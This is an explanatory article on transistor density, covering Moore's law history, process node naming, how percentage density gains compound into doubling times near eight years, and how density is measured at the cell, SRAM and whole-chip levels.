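# Transistor density growth when doubling takes about eight years: how small gains compound, how they are measured, and what they mean for AI compute

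## Transistors, process nodes and Moore's law

Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area, usually given in millions per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). It once doubled about every two years. The gains that chip manufacturers state for their new processes between 2020 and 2028 imply a doubling time nearer eight years. That figure is calculated from the manufacturers' numbers and is not an official statistic. It depends on the measure of density and the start and end dates used.

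A transistor is an electrical switch. Current can flow between two terminals, the source and the drain, and a third terminal between them, the gate, turns it on or off. Four transistors make a NAND gate, one of the simplest circuits that compute. Six hold one bit of SRAM, the fast memory on the same chip as the logic. Processors consist largely of such small circuits, repeated and connected by layers of metal wire. The first microprocessor, the Intel 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018). By 2020 a good smartphone processor had about 100 million per square millimetre, the journalist Samuel K. Moore reported in *The Node Is Nonsense*.

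When transistors are packed more closely, electrons have less far to travel, so the transistors switch faster, and the shorter wires take less power to drive. The largest benefit is a lower price per transistor. Gordon Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, said that the industry had sold finished silicon for about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in it. That is roughly 25 US cents per square millimetre. If the price per unit of area holds steady, doubling the density halves the price per transistor.

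González cites a rule of thumb from the engineer Fred Pollack that a processor's performance grows with about the square root of its area. By this rule, doubling the transistors raises performance by only about 40 percent. This is partly because wiring can grow faster than the number of blocks it connects. Splitting the work among several processors on one chip avoids some of this problem, provided the work comes in independent pieces.

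Manufacturers build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cut each wafer into separate chips, or dies. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is Taiwan's TSMC. A process node is a named generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N5 or N3. By 2020, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still competing to develop the newest nodes.

### What Moore forecast in 1965 and 1975

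Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He began with the cost of each component, which depends on how many a chip holds. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but past some point so many finished chips have faults that the cost of each working component rises again. By Moore's estimate, this cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip in 1965. He found that this number had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year" and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

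Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 looks slightly off, because fifty doubled ten times is 51,200, as Tom Halfhill pointed out in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report (2004). Moore's later account probably explains the difference. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled that his line began with a single transistor in 1959 and ran up to a laboratory device with about sixty components in 1965. Doubling one component every year from 1959 to 1975, sixteen times in all, gives 65,536.

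Moore counted resistors and diodes as components, as well as transistors. He forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, rather than on the largest chip anyone could build. The forecast did not require finer manufacturing. The tolerances of 1965 already allowed 250,000 components per square inch, or about 390 per square millimetre, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Engineers had to pack them without wasting space and get enough working chips from each wafer.

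Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, found that yearly doubling had held up well. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three sources: larger chips, finer lines, and "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant removing unused space between components. The table gives his factors, and its last column divides sixteen years by the number of doublings in each factor.

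| Growth from 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | about 20 | 3.7 |
| Density, from finer lines | about 32 | 3.2 |
| Density, from cleverness | about 100 | 2.4 |
| Density, both sources together | about 3,200 | 1.4 |
| Components per chip | about 65,000 | 1.0 |

Clever design had contributed the most to the growth, but Moore thought it could add at most another factor of four, because the densest memory chips of the day had almost no idle space left. Without it, he wrote, the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. The slowdown came immediately. Moore had expected charge-coupled device memory to keep yearly doubling going for a few more years, but according to his 2006 account, it failed as a product because stray radiation erased its bits.

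The two-year forecast was for components per chip, and it depended on chips getting larger, because finer lines alone had been doubling density only about every three years.

### Three claims with one name

Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, coined the term "Moore's law" some years after the 1965 article. People now use it for at least three claims, and some can be true while others are false.

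Transistors per chip is the quantity closest to what Moore plotted. It grows when density grows, but also when a manufacturer makes a bigger chip. Density is the number of transistors per unit of area. The two are easy to confuse, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) introduces a chart of transistors per chip as a chart of "transistor density". This can be very misleading, because by Moore's factors the count per chip rose twenty times as much as density did from 1959 to 1975.

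Moore himself cared most about the claim that cost per transistor would fall. His 1965 article forecast that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make, and four decades later he wrote that the law "is really about economics". In *Moore's Law*, William Holt (2016), then head of manufacturing at Intel, wrote that cost per transistor equals cost per unit of area multiplied by area per transistor. Density determines only the area per transistor, so if a new node raises density by 20 percent and the processed silicon also costs 20 percent more per square millimetre, a transistor costs the same as before. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law combines two of the claims in one sentence, that transistors per chip double every two years and that they do so "with minimal rise in cost". Whether "Moore's law" still holds may therefore depend on which claim is meant.

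One version of Moore's law gives the doubling time as 18 months, a figure Moore never forecast. "I never said 18 months", he told Scientific American's west coast editor in an interview published in Gibbs (1997), *Gordon E. Moore*. He later told Engineer Live that the figure probably came from David House, a colleague at Intel, and that it described computing power. Performance could grow faster than the transistor count because each new generation of transistors was also faster, at least until the early 2000s, when heat began to limit chips. Halfhill instead attributed the figure to people who could not choose between 12 and 24 months and split the difference. The figure also has some basis as a transistor count, since Moore recalled in an interview in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended* that the industry did double transistors per chip every 18 months for a while.

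The doubling interval matters a great deal over a long period. Halfhill projected transistor counts from 50 in 1965 to 2004 using three intervals. Doubling every 24 months gave 37 million transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 12 months 27.4 trillion. Intel's newest Itanium 2 at the time, a server processor that sold for more than $4,000, had 592 million.

Halfhill also reported a proposal from Dave Epstein, a member of the newsletter's editorial board, to let the doubling time itself grow, starting at 12 months in 1970 and lengthening by six months every decade. Halfhill noted that this rule did not quite fit the data. Extended to 2020, it gives a doubling time of three and a half years, well below eight, even though it assumes diminishing returns. The rule concerned transistors per chip, so it is not a direct test of density.

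### Node names and the 0.7 shrink

Transistor density doubles when engineers shrink every length in a circuit to about 0.7 of the original. The width and height of the rectangle it occupies each fall by 30 percent, so the area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the original. Slightly more than two of the smaller circuits fit in the space one used to take.

For most of the industry's history, each new generation shrank a transistor's dimensions to about 0.7 of their previous size, which doubled density. In 1997 Moore described a shrink of this size roughly every three years. He recalled in 2006 that once everyone had recognised the three-year rhythm, companies began moving to a new generation every two years to get ahead of their competitors. Holt's history is less regular, with three-year gaps common in the 1970s, then gaps of one to five years, and a concerted push for two years in the 1990s.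 Doubling density every two years requires both a full 0.7 shrink and a new node every two years. If the shrink is smaller or the wait is longer, doubling takes longer.

Node names come from this period of regular shrinking. A transistor's gate length (the distance between its source and drain) used to be nearly equal to the metal half-pitch (half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next). Engineers named the node after that shared length, in micrometres at first and later in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), so customers could learn a physical dimension of the chip from the name.

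In the mid-1990s the two lengths diverged, because chipmakers shrank gates more than other features to make transistors switch faster. Sources differ slightly on the date. Intel (2021) puts the break between node name and gate length in 1997, while TechInsights' *Pat Gelsinger Takes us on a Trip Down Memory Lane* places it just after the 0.35-micrometre generation. The TechInsights article gives a gate length of about 90 nanometres for the 180-nanometre node, and Samuel Moore reported 70 nanometres for the 130-nanometre node.

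Later the mismatch reversed, and features were larger than the node's name implied. When Intel changed the shape of its transistors at the 22-nanometre node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long and the metal half-pitch was 40 nanometres. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who chairs an international roadmap for the industry, told Samuel Moore that the node number had by then "absolutely no meaning". The roadmap's figures for the 5-nanometre generation support his point, with 48 nanometres from one gate to the next and 36 from one wire to the next.

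The names nevertheless kept shrinking by a factor of about 0.7 at each step: 130, 90, 65, 45, 32, 22. Anyone who still reads them as lengths will expect density to double, or sometimes more than double, at each step. In 2021, for example, Intel renamed its nodes and called the successor to its 10nm SuperFin process Intel 7. Read as lengths, 10 and 7 would imply a doubling of density, but the announcement listed 10 to 15 percent more performance per watt and no gain in area. From Intel 7 to Intel 4, the names would imply about three times the density, but an Intel support page gives roughly a factor of two, for one library of logic circuits.

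So a node's name doesn't indicate its density, and customers have to look at the density gain the foundry states. For recent nodes, that gain is often 15 or 20 percent. A 20 percent gain corresponds to shrinking both dimensions of a circuit by a little under 9 percent, and a 15 percent gain to shrinking them by a little under 7 percent. Under the old naming convention, a 20 percent gain would have taken a 5-nanometre node to about 4.6 nanometres.

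A density gain of 15 or 20 percent from a new node looks small next to the old doubling, but it compounds with every earlier gain. To judge it, anyone planning around future chips also needs to know how many years the foundry took to deliver it.

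## How percentage gains compound into a doubling time

Suppose a foundry raises density by 20 percent every two years. Each gain applies to chips that are already denser, so density reaches 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times its starting value after four years, 1.73 times after six and 2.07 times after eight. Density therefore doubles in slightly less than eight years, even though four gains of 20 percent add up to only 80 percent.

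To find the exact point, write the total gain as a factor g, so that a 20 percent gain is g = 1.2, and let n be the number of years it took. If density grew by the same fraction r every year, each year multiplied it by 1 + r, and n years multiplied it by (1 + r)^n. Setting this equal to g and taking the nth root gives the annualised rate:

r = g^(1/n) − 1

A 20 percent gain over two years is an annualised rate of 9.5 percent, since the square root of 1.2 is 1.095. The rate is slightly less than 10 percent because the second year's growth builds on the first.

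The doubling time T is the number of years after which (1 + r)^T equals 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the power into a product, T × ln(1 + r) = ln 2. Since ln(1 + r) is the same as ln g divided by n,

T = n × ln 2 / ln g

Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by ln 1.2 (0.182) gives 3.8, so density doubles after 3.8 gains of 20 percent. At two years per gain, that takes 7.6 years.

Transistor density jumps when a new node enters production and then stays flat until the next one. The annualised rate is the steady growth rate that would have produced the same density over the same period. A doubling time calculated from a single node is an extrapolation, because it depends on later nodes bringing the same percentage gain at the same intervals.

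Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so analysts with measurements from many years can fit a line to the logarithm of the quantity. The network engineer dipsingh did this in *Transistor Advances* for transistors per chip from 1970 to 2020. The base-ten logarithm rose by 0.1518 a year, which is about 42 percent annual growth. The base-ten logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so the doubling time was 0.301 / 0.1518, or 1.98 years. Some of that growth came from bigger chips, so density itself grew more slowly.

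### The rule of 72

Dividing 72 by the yearly percentage gain gives a quick estimate of the doubling time. At 9 percent, the estimate is 8 years and the exact figure is 8.04. Luca Pacioli published the rule in 1494 for money lent at interest.

The rule of 72 estimates the doubling time in years by dividing 72 by the annual percentage growth. It works because ln(1 + r), where r is the annual growth rate as a decimal, is close to r when r is small, which makes the doubling time roughly 0.693 / r. For very small rates, the right number to divide by the percentage is therefore about 69.3. That number rises with the growth rate because ln(1 + r) falls further below r, and it passes 72 at about 8 percent. At 41.4 percent a year, the rate that doubles density in two years, it is almost 83, so the rule of 72 gives 1.74 years, about 13 percent too short. At 100 percent a year, the rule gives 0.72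 years, but the actual doubling time is one year.

So the rule of 72 suits recent density growth but fails for the growth of earlier decades. Annualising a node's gain before applying the rule is also safer. For a 20 percent gain per two-year node, dividing 72 by 20 gives 3.6 nodes, or 7.2 years. Dividing 72 by the annualised gain of 9.5 percent gives almost exactly the correct answer of 7.6 years.

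### What each doubling time requires

The same formulas can be used in reverse to calculate growth from a doubling time. If density doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(n/T) over n years. The table shows this growth over a single year, between nodes two and three years apart, and over a decade.

| Doubling time | Gain per year | Gain per two-year node | Gain per three-year node | Growth in a decade |
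|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41.4% | 100% | 183% | 32x |
| 3 years | 26.0% | 59% | 100% | 10x |
| 5 years | 14.9% | 32% | 52% | 4x |
| 8 years | 9.05% | 19% | 30% | 2.4x |

The yearly gain in the top row is between four and five times the gain in the bottom row. After a decade, the faster trend yields more than 13 times the density of the slower one, and after two decades about 180 times (1,024x against 5.7x). A foundry that introduces a node every two years needs a density gain of only 19 percent per node to stay on the eight-year trend, so gains of 15 or 20 percent are compatible with a doubling time of about eight years.

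Few people can judge such differences without calculating. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, on two growth rates that also appear in the table. In their scenario, an infection starts with 974 cases and grows by 26 percent a day, doubling every three days. Public health measures could slow growth to 9 percent a day, so that cases double every eight days. After 30 days, there are about a million cases at the faster rate and about 13,000 at the slower one.

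Some students saw the daily percentages and others saw the doubling times, and none were supposed to use a calculator. For the fast version, the median guess was 15,000 cases with percentages and 256,000 with doubling times. Both guesses are far too low, but the second is much closer. In a further analysis of the experiment, *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reported that 83 percent of the students who saw percentages expected most others to guess too low, yet 90 percent of that group guessed too low themselves.

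Other students had to estimate how long the measures would delay the millionth case. The right answer is about 50 days. The median guess was 60 days when growth was given as percentages and 50 when it was given as doubling times. Engineers comparing nodes may do better than students guessing about an epidemic over weeks, but the arithmetic is the same. The result is a good reason to express a density gain as time.

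### Turning a gain into months of progress

A density gain is worth as many months as the trend would have taken to produce it:

months = 12 × T × ln g / ln 2

A density gain by a factor of g is ln g / ln 2 of a doubling. A 20 percent gain is therefore about 26 percent of a doubling, since ln 1.2 / ln 2 = 0.182 / 0.693 = 0.263. That gain takes about 6 months if density doubles every two years, and about 25 months if it doubles every eight years.

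| Density gain | Months on a 2-year trend | On a 3-year trend | On a 5-year trend | On an 8-year trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15% | 5 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 20% | 6 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| 50% | 14 | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| 100% | 24 | 36 | 60 | 96 |

A foundry that takes two years to increase transistor density by 20 percent is about 18 months behind the old pace of doubling every two years, but about a month ahead of the pace needed to double every eight years.

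TSMC (2026) plans to start producing N2U, a variant of its 2-nanometre technology, in 2028, with 2 to 3 percent more logic density than the earlier variant N2P. Logic density leaves out memory and analog circuits. When density doubled every two years, a 3 percent gain equalled one month of progress, so hardly anyone would have planned a product around it. On an eight-year trend it equals four months, which can matter to a company that releases a new chip every year.

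The chip holds only 3 percent more transistors in either case, but a customer would otherwise wait longer for them when the trend is slower. A slow trend therefore makes every improvement look larger when it is expressed in months, and a marketing department could make a minor variant sound impressive by quoting the months without the doubling time.

Policy researchers have used the same conversion for much larger gains. *AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, equates a thousandfold efficiency advantage over a general-purpose processor with 26 years of improvement under Moore's law. A factor of 1,000 is just under ten doublings, which implies an average of 2.6 years per doubling. At eight years per doubling, the same advantage would equal about 80 years of improvement. These figures concern efficiency rather than density, but they show how much the equivalent number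 of years depends on the assumed doubling time.

### Why the time between nodes matters

For a given gain per node, doubling time is proportional to n, the number of years between nodes. If density rises 20 percent every two years, it doubles in 7.6 years. If the same gain takes three years, doubling takes 11.4 years. To stay on an eight-year trend with three years between nodes, a foundry needs a density gain of about 30 percent from each node.

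Foundries announce the percentage gain but leave readers to work out the interval between nodes. TSMC (2025), for instance, announced more than 20 percent higher logic density for A14 than for N2, with N2 due in volume production in late 2025 and A14 in 2028. Depending on the month, the interval could be from a little over two years to about three. At a gain of exactly 20 percent, that uncertainty changes the doubling time by more than three years. Both dates should also mark the same event, because counting from one node's announcement to the next node's first product would add years unrelated to density.

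A large gain can also be slow if it takes long enough. In 2017, Intel expected to raise density 2.7 times between its 14-nanometre and 10-nanometre nodes, more than the traditional doubling. TOP500's *Intel Holds Pep Rally for Moore's Law* pointed out that the nodes were about three and a half years apart. Doubling every two years would have raised density 3.4 times over that period. Intel's planned gain worked out to a doubling time of 2.4 years.

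The 18-month version of Moore's law may come partly from the same calculation. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, from the mid-1970s each new generation of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, stored four times as many bits per chip as the last and arrived about three years after it. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so each doubling took about 18 months. Both the size of the increase and the time between generations are needed to tell whether memory was growing faster or slower than Moore had forecast.

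### Common mistakes with percentages

Chen and Rao, in *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, argue that people often add successive percentages as if they were whole numbers. Two successive changes a and b, written as fractions, total a + b + ab, so adding them leaves out ab. A gain of 30 percent followed by one of 25 percent comes to 62.5 percent, not 55. In a shop, they found that two successive discounts brought in more buyers and more profit than one discount of the same real value.

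Density gains multiply, so adding them makes progress look too slow. Three gains of 20 percent over six years multiply to 1.728, which gives a doubling time of 7.6 years. Adding them gives 1.6 and a doubling time of 8.8 years. Treating yearly growth as a straight line causes a larger error. Density that grows by 9 percent of its original value each year takes 11.1 years to double, compared with 8.04 years if the growth compounds. Adding reductions in area overstates the saving. A cut of 30 percent followed by one of 25 percent removes 47.5 percent of the area, while adding them gives 55 percent.

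Dividing 100 percent by eight overstates the annual growth rate of density that doubles in eight years. The result is 12.5 percent, but because each year's gain compounds, density growing at that rate would double in 5.9 years.

Averaging uneven gains can cause a similar error. If one node adds 80 percent and the next adds 10 percent, each after two years, density grows by a factor of 1.8 × 1.1 = 1.98 in four years, for a doubling time of 4.1 years. The arithmetic mean of the gains, 45 percent, would imply 3.7 years. The correct average is the geometric mean of the growth factors, which is the square root of 1.98, or a gain of about 41 percent per node.

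Averaging the doubling times is far worse. The node with the 80 percent gain implies a doubling time of 2.4 years and the node with the 10 percent gain implies 14.5 years, so the mean is 8.5 years, more than twice the right answer. Multiplying all the gains together and using the total number of years avoids these errors.

Readers can mistake area saved for density gained, because foundries sometimes state how much smaller a circuit becomes instead of how many more circuits fit. If a new node saves a fraction s of the area, the same circuit takes up 1 − s of its old space, and density rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Cutting the area by 50 percent raises density by 100 percent. The two percentages are closer for small changes, so TSMC's 6 percent area saving from A14 to its successor A13 is a density gain of 6.4 percent.

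Shoppers make this mistake too. In *When More Is Less*, Chen, Marmorstein and colleagues (2012) sold hand lotion in a small shop for 16 weeks, alternating weekly between 35 percent off the price and 50 percent more lotion at the usual price. Getting 50 percent more lowers the unit price by 33.3 percent, so the discount was a slightly better deal. But the shop sold an average of 3.4 bottles a week with the extra lotion and 1.9 with the discount. Chen and colleagues attribute such preferences to people comparing the percentages without considering what each is a percentage of.

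TSMC's 2026 announcement gives both kinds of figure for N16HV, its process for chips that drive displays. The process offers 41 percent more gate density in smartphones and 40 percent less die area in displays worn close to the eye. These percentages aren't interchangeable. Raising density by 41 percent saves only 29 percent of the area, while fitting the same circuits into 40 percent less area raises density by 67 percent. Both figures can be right because they describe different products.

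Foundries often release improved versions of a node, and a gain can be counted twice if each version is compared with the same older node. Samsung (2022) said that, compared with its 5-nanometre process, the first version of its 3-nanometre process cut area by 16 percent and the second would cut it by 35 percent. These cuts equal density gains of 19 and 54 percent. The 54 percent already includes the first gain, so the second version is about 29 percent denser than the first. Multiplying 1.19 by 1.54 would wrongly give a total gain of 83 percent. With an eight-year doubling time, that error overstates progress by two years.

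The same mistake is possible with TSMC's plans. The 20 percent gain for A14 is relative to the original N2, so multiplying it by the 2 or 3 percent gain from the N2U variant overstates the total. TSMC compares A13 with A14, so those two gains can be multiplied if they measure the same kind of density. It helps to write down which node each figure starts from before combining them.

### Why long doubling times are uncertain

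When growth is slow, the doubling time is hard to estimate precisely. Suppose the best estimate of yearly growth in density is 9 percent, give or take two percentage points. At 11 percent, density doubles in 6.6 years, and at 7 percent, it takes 10.2 years. If growth were 41 percent, the same two-point error would put the doubling time between 1.94 and 2.10 years, a range of only about two months.

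The sensitivity of the doubling time to the growth rate rises roughly with the square of the doubling time. A change of one percentage point in annual growth shifts the doubling time by about ten months when growth is near 9 percent, and by about half a month when it is near 41 percent. Starting from 9 percent, a two-point drop in growth lengthens the doubling time by 2.2 years, while a two-point rise shortens it by 1.4 years. As growth approaches zero, the doubling time increases without limit.

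Estimates of annual density growth can easily be off by two percentage points. A 15 percent gain over two years is 7.2 percent a year, which doubles density in 9.9 years, while a 20 percent gain over the same period is 9.5 percent a year, which doubles it in 7.6 years. If the node with the 20 percent gain arrives six months late, its doubling time rises from 7.6 to 9.5 years. So when a foundry rounds its gain to the nearest five percent, or gives only the year of production, readers cannot tell a doubling time of eight years from one of nine or ten.

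Density after a fixed period is less sensitive to the growth rate than the doubling time is. Ten years of growth at 7 to 11 percent a year multiply density by 2.0 to 2.8, a range whose top is 44 percent above its bottom. At 39 to 43 percent a year, density grows 27 to 36 times, and the top is 33 percent above the bottom. A chip designer estimating how many transistors will fit in a given area a decade from now therefore faces only slightly more relative uncertainty than in the era of fast growth. Predicting the year when density will have doubled is much harder. Counting from the end of 2026, growth of 7 to 11 percent a year puts that date between the summer of 2033 and the spring of 2037.

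## How transistor density is measured

TSMC's move from its N7 node to N5 raised transistor density by 28 percent, 52 percent or as much as 84 percent, depending on the measure. If density doubles every eight years, the smallest gain equals almost three years of progress and the largest about seven. Engineers measure density at several levels, from the dimensions of one logic gate to the transistor count of a finished chip, and a gain at one level rarely carries over in full to the next.

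### Gate pitch and cell height

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors such as a NAND gate. The cells sit side by side in rows of fixed height. Each cell's width is a whole-number multiple of the contacted poly pitch (CPP), the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. That distance has to fit the gate, the insulating spacers beside it and a metal contact, according to the trade site SemiWiki. Cell height depends largely on how many wires must cross the cell, so engineers often measure it in wiring tracks.

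Multiplying CPP by cell height gives the area of a slice of the row one step wide. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) lists figures from imec, a Belgian research centre that publishes a long-range plan for the industry. For a node of the 2-nanometre class, the CPP is 48 nanometres and the cell height is about 132 nanometres, or six tracks with 22 nanometres from one wire to the next. A slice therefore covers 48 × 132 = 6,336 square nanometres.

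A two-input NAND gate is three steps wide and covers 19,008 square nanometres. A square millimetre is a trillion square nanometres, so it can hold about 53 million of these gates. Each gate has four transistors, which gives a density of about 210 million transistors per square millimetre.

Anyone with an electron microscope and a chip can check these dimensions. The semiconductor newsletter Angstronomics used images of an Apple phone processor to measure N5, and found a CPP of 51 nanometres and a cell height of 210 nanometres. Its figures for N7 are 57 and 240. The area of a slice therefore shrank from 13,680 square nanometres on N7 to 10,710 on N5, a density gain of 28 percent.

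That figure is too low, because the cells also became narrower. On N7, neighbouring cells needed two dummy gates between them to keep their currents apart, and on N5 they needed only one. A NAND gate therefore went from four steps wide to three, and the area of a slice does not reflect this.

A cruder version of the measure multiplies CPP by the metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next, and ignores cell height. The metal pitch fell from 40 nanometres on N7 to 28 on N5, so this version shows a gain of 60 percent. But cell height shrank proportionally less than the metal pitch, because TSMC fitted five signal wires across each cell instead of four, and the new way of separating cells needed extra contacts at the edge of the row.

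The metal pitch is even less reliable for comparing two manufacturers. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. Its tightest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 in Intel's newest laptop chips. Yet SMIC's process was only about as dense as TSMC's N6, a variant of N7, and the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that it was 38 percent less dense than Intel's.

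### Bohr's weighted logic density

Mark Bohr, then Intel's director of process architecture and integration, proposed a fuller measure in 2017. Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, objected that pitches make no allowance for the different kinds of cell in a designer's library. They also show only how a node compares with an earlier one, and Bohr wanted an absolute number of transistors per square millimetre. The formula, which the industry had used before and dropped, averages the density of one very small cell and one large one:

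density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

The small cell is a two-input NAND gate. The large one is a scan flip-flop, which holds one bit until the next tick of the chip's clock and has extra inputs for testing. Bohr chose the weights to reflect the ratio of very small to very large cells in typical designs.

Angstronomics puts 32 transistors in a flip-flop 19 steps wide, the width Intel gave for its own. With the imec dimensions, the calculation runs as follows:

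| Cell | Transistors | Area (nm²) | Density (MTr/mm²) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND gate | 4 | 19,008 | 210.4 | 0.6 | 126.3 |
| Scan flip-flop | 32 | 120,384 | 265.8 | 0.4 | 106.3 |
| Weighted logic density | | | | | 232.6 |

If the cells keep these widths, the formula reduces to 1.474 divided by the area of a slice in square micrometres. Intel's 10-nanometre process had a CPP of 54 nanometres and a cell height of 272 nanometres, which gives 100.3 MTr/mm², close to Intel's own figure of 100.8.

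Averaging the densities is correct only if the weights are shares of area, with NAND gates filling 60 percent of the logic area. Bohr's description of the weights could also mean that 60 percent of the cells are NAND gates. In that case, the much larger flip-flops would fill four fifths of the area, and the same dimensions would give 255 MTr/mm².

Intel stood to gain from the proposal because its 10-nanometre process scored higher than TSMC's N7, despite the larger number in the Intel process's name. Angstronomics calculated 90.6 MTr/mm² for N7. Still, Bohr's measure includes reductions in area that pitch measurements leave out. N5 scores 137.6 MTr/mm², 52 percent more than N7, because the formula accounts for the narrower gap between cells.

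The density figure normally describes the densest cells a foundry offers, but many chips need faster cells, which are taller to make room for transistors that carry more current. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) calculated three densities for N3E, TSMC's main 3-nanometre process: 215.6 MTr/mm² for the shortest cells, 182.5 for taller ones, and 124.0 for the tallest with a wider gate spacing. The fastest cells therefore have less than 60 percent of the density of the shortest ones.

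Estimates for the same node can also differ widely when the manufacturer does not publish its dimensions. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, complained that TSMC's conference paper on N2 gave no pitches. TechInsights put N2 at 313 MTr/mm², according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Intel’s 18A found to be faster but TSMC’s N2 is denser*, about a third more than the imec dimensions imply. Jones says TechInsights started from its own measurements of N3E and applied TSMC's stated improvement. If that improvement was 15 percent, TechInsights' figure for N3E was about 270, far above WikiChip Fuse's 215.6, so the two estimates already disagree about the older node.

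Multiplying a known density by a foundry's stated gain caused a larger error with N5. TSMC had announced a logic density gain of about 1.8 times over N7, though its statements ranged from 1.7 to 1.84. Using this method, analysts got figures such as 171 MTr/mm². That is 24 percent above the 137.6 MTr/mm² that Angstronomics later measured, an error equal to two and a half years of growth when density doubles every eight years.

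TSMC instead laid out the same processor core, Arm's Cortex-A72, on both nodes and compared the areas. A core can be small and slow or large and fast on either node, so the gain depends on which two versions the foundry compares. Angstronomics accepts that a whole core is closer to real use than two cells are, because it includes the wiring. But it found that finished N5 chips matched Bohr's measure better than TSMC's claim.

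### SRAM cells and SRAM arrays

Bohr left SRAM out of the formula because the amount of it varies so much between chips, and recommended that manufacturers publish the size of the SRAM cell separately. On N5, a cell stores one bit and covers 0.021 square micrometres, so a square millimetre filled entirely with cells would hold 47.6 million bits, or 47.6 megabits (Mb).

No real memory reaches that density, because an array also needs circuits that select a row of cells, write to them and amplify the faint signals they give when read. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) estimated 31.8 mebibits per square millimetre for N3E, which has the same cell as N5. A mebibit is 1,048,576 bits, so the estimate equals 33.3 Mb per square millimetre, and the cells fill about 70 percent of the array. Jones calculated a similar share for N7. At 25.0 Mb per square millimetre, cells of 0.027 square micrometres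 each cover 67.5 percent of the area.

Because this share varies from node to node, arrays can become denser while the cell stays the same size. This may have happened at N2. A conference abstract on TSMC's *Logic* research page reports a density of about 38 Mb per square millimetre, but press reports disagree on the cell size. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave about 0.0175 square micrometres before the conference, while Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* gave 0.021 from a more detailed TSMC presentation a few months later.

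If the larger cell size is correct, bits fill 80 percent of N2's array, and TSMC's whole improvement came from shrinking the supporting circuits. If the smaller one is correct, they fill 67 percent, about the same as on N7. The larger figure is better supported because it comes with a description of a specific memory block, and Jones noted that the original paper gave no cell size.

The density gain at TSMC's next node, A14, depends on which earlier cell size it is compared with. A14 has a cell of less than 0.017 square micrometres, according to *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The density gain is at least 24 percent if the earlier cell is 0.021 square micrometres, which would make it the first substantial gain since N5, but it could be as little as 3 percent if the earlier cell is 0.0175.

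### Mixed chip density

Foundries also publish a single density figure for a mix of circuit types. TSMC's "chip density" describes a hypothetical chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits (Shilov, 2022, *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*). Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as those at the chip's external connections, barely shrink from one node to the next.

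To find the gain for such a chip, shrink each part separately and add up the areas. N3E offered 1.6 times the logic density of N5 by TSMC's figures, while SRAM and analog circuits stayed essentially the same size. A chip of 100 square millimetres on N5 would change like this:

| Part | Area on N5 (mm²) | Density gain | Area on N3E (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 50 | 1.6x | 31.25 |
| SRAM | 30 | 1.0x | 30 |
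| Analog | 20 | 1.0x | 20 |
| Whole chip | 100 | 1.23x | 81.25 |

The same transistors now fit into 81.25 square millimetres instead of 100, so a 60 percent gain in logic density raises the whole chip's density by only 23 percent (100 / 81.25 = 1.23). Even if the logic took up no area, the other half of the chip would remain, so the chip's density could at most double.

Averaging the density gains directly gives 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3, which is too high for this chip. Its logic takes up only 38 percent of the area on N3E, so the logic gain should count for less. The average would be right for a chip that has the 50/30/20 mix after the move, because 100 square millimetres of that chip on N3E would have needed 80 + 30 + 20 = 130 on N5. Shilov's table lists TSMC's gain for N3E as about 1.3, so TSMC may apply the mix to the new chip or simply average the gains.

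The mix has also changed. In 2020, when N5 was new, TSMC's Geoffrey Yeap described a typical phone processor as 60 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 10 percent analog and input/output circuits, according to SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*. With those shares on the old node, N3E's density gain would be 29 percent instead of 23. A fixed mix also becomes outdated because logic shrinks more than SRAM does. In WikiChip Fuse's 2022 example of a simplified chip with no analog circuits, SRAM's share of the area grew from 22.5 percent on N5 to nearly 30 percent on the 3-nanometre node, although the amount of memory stayed the same.

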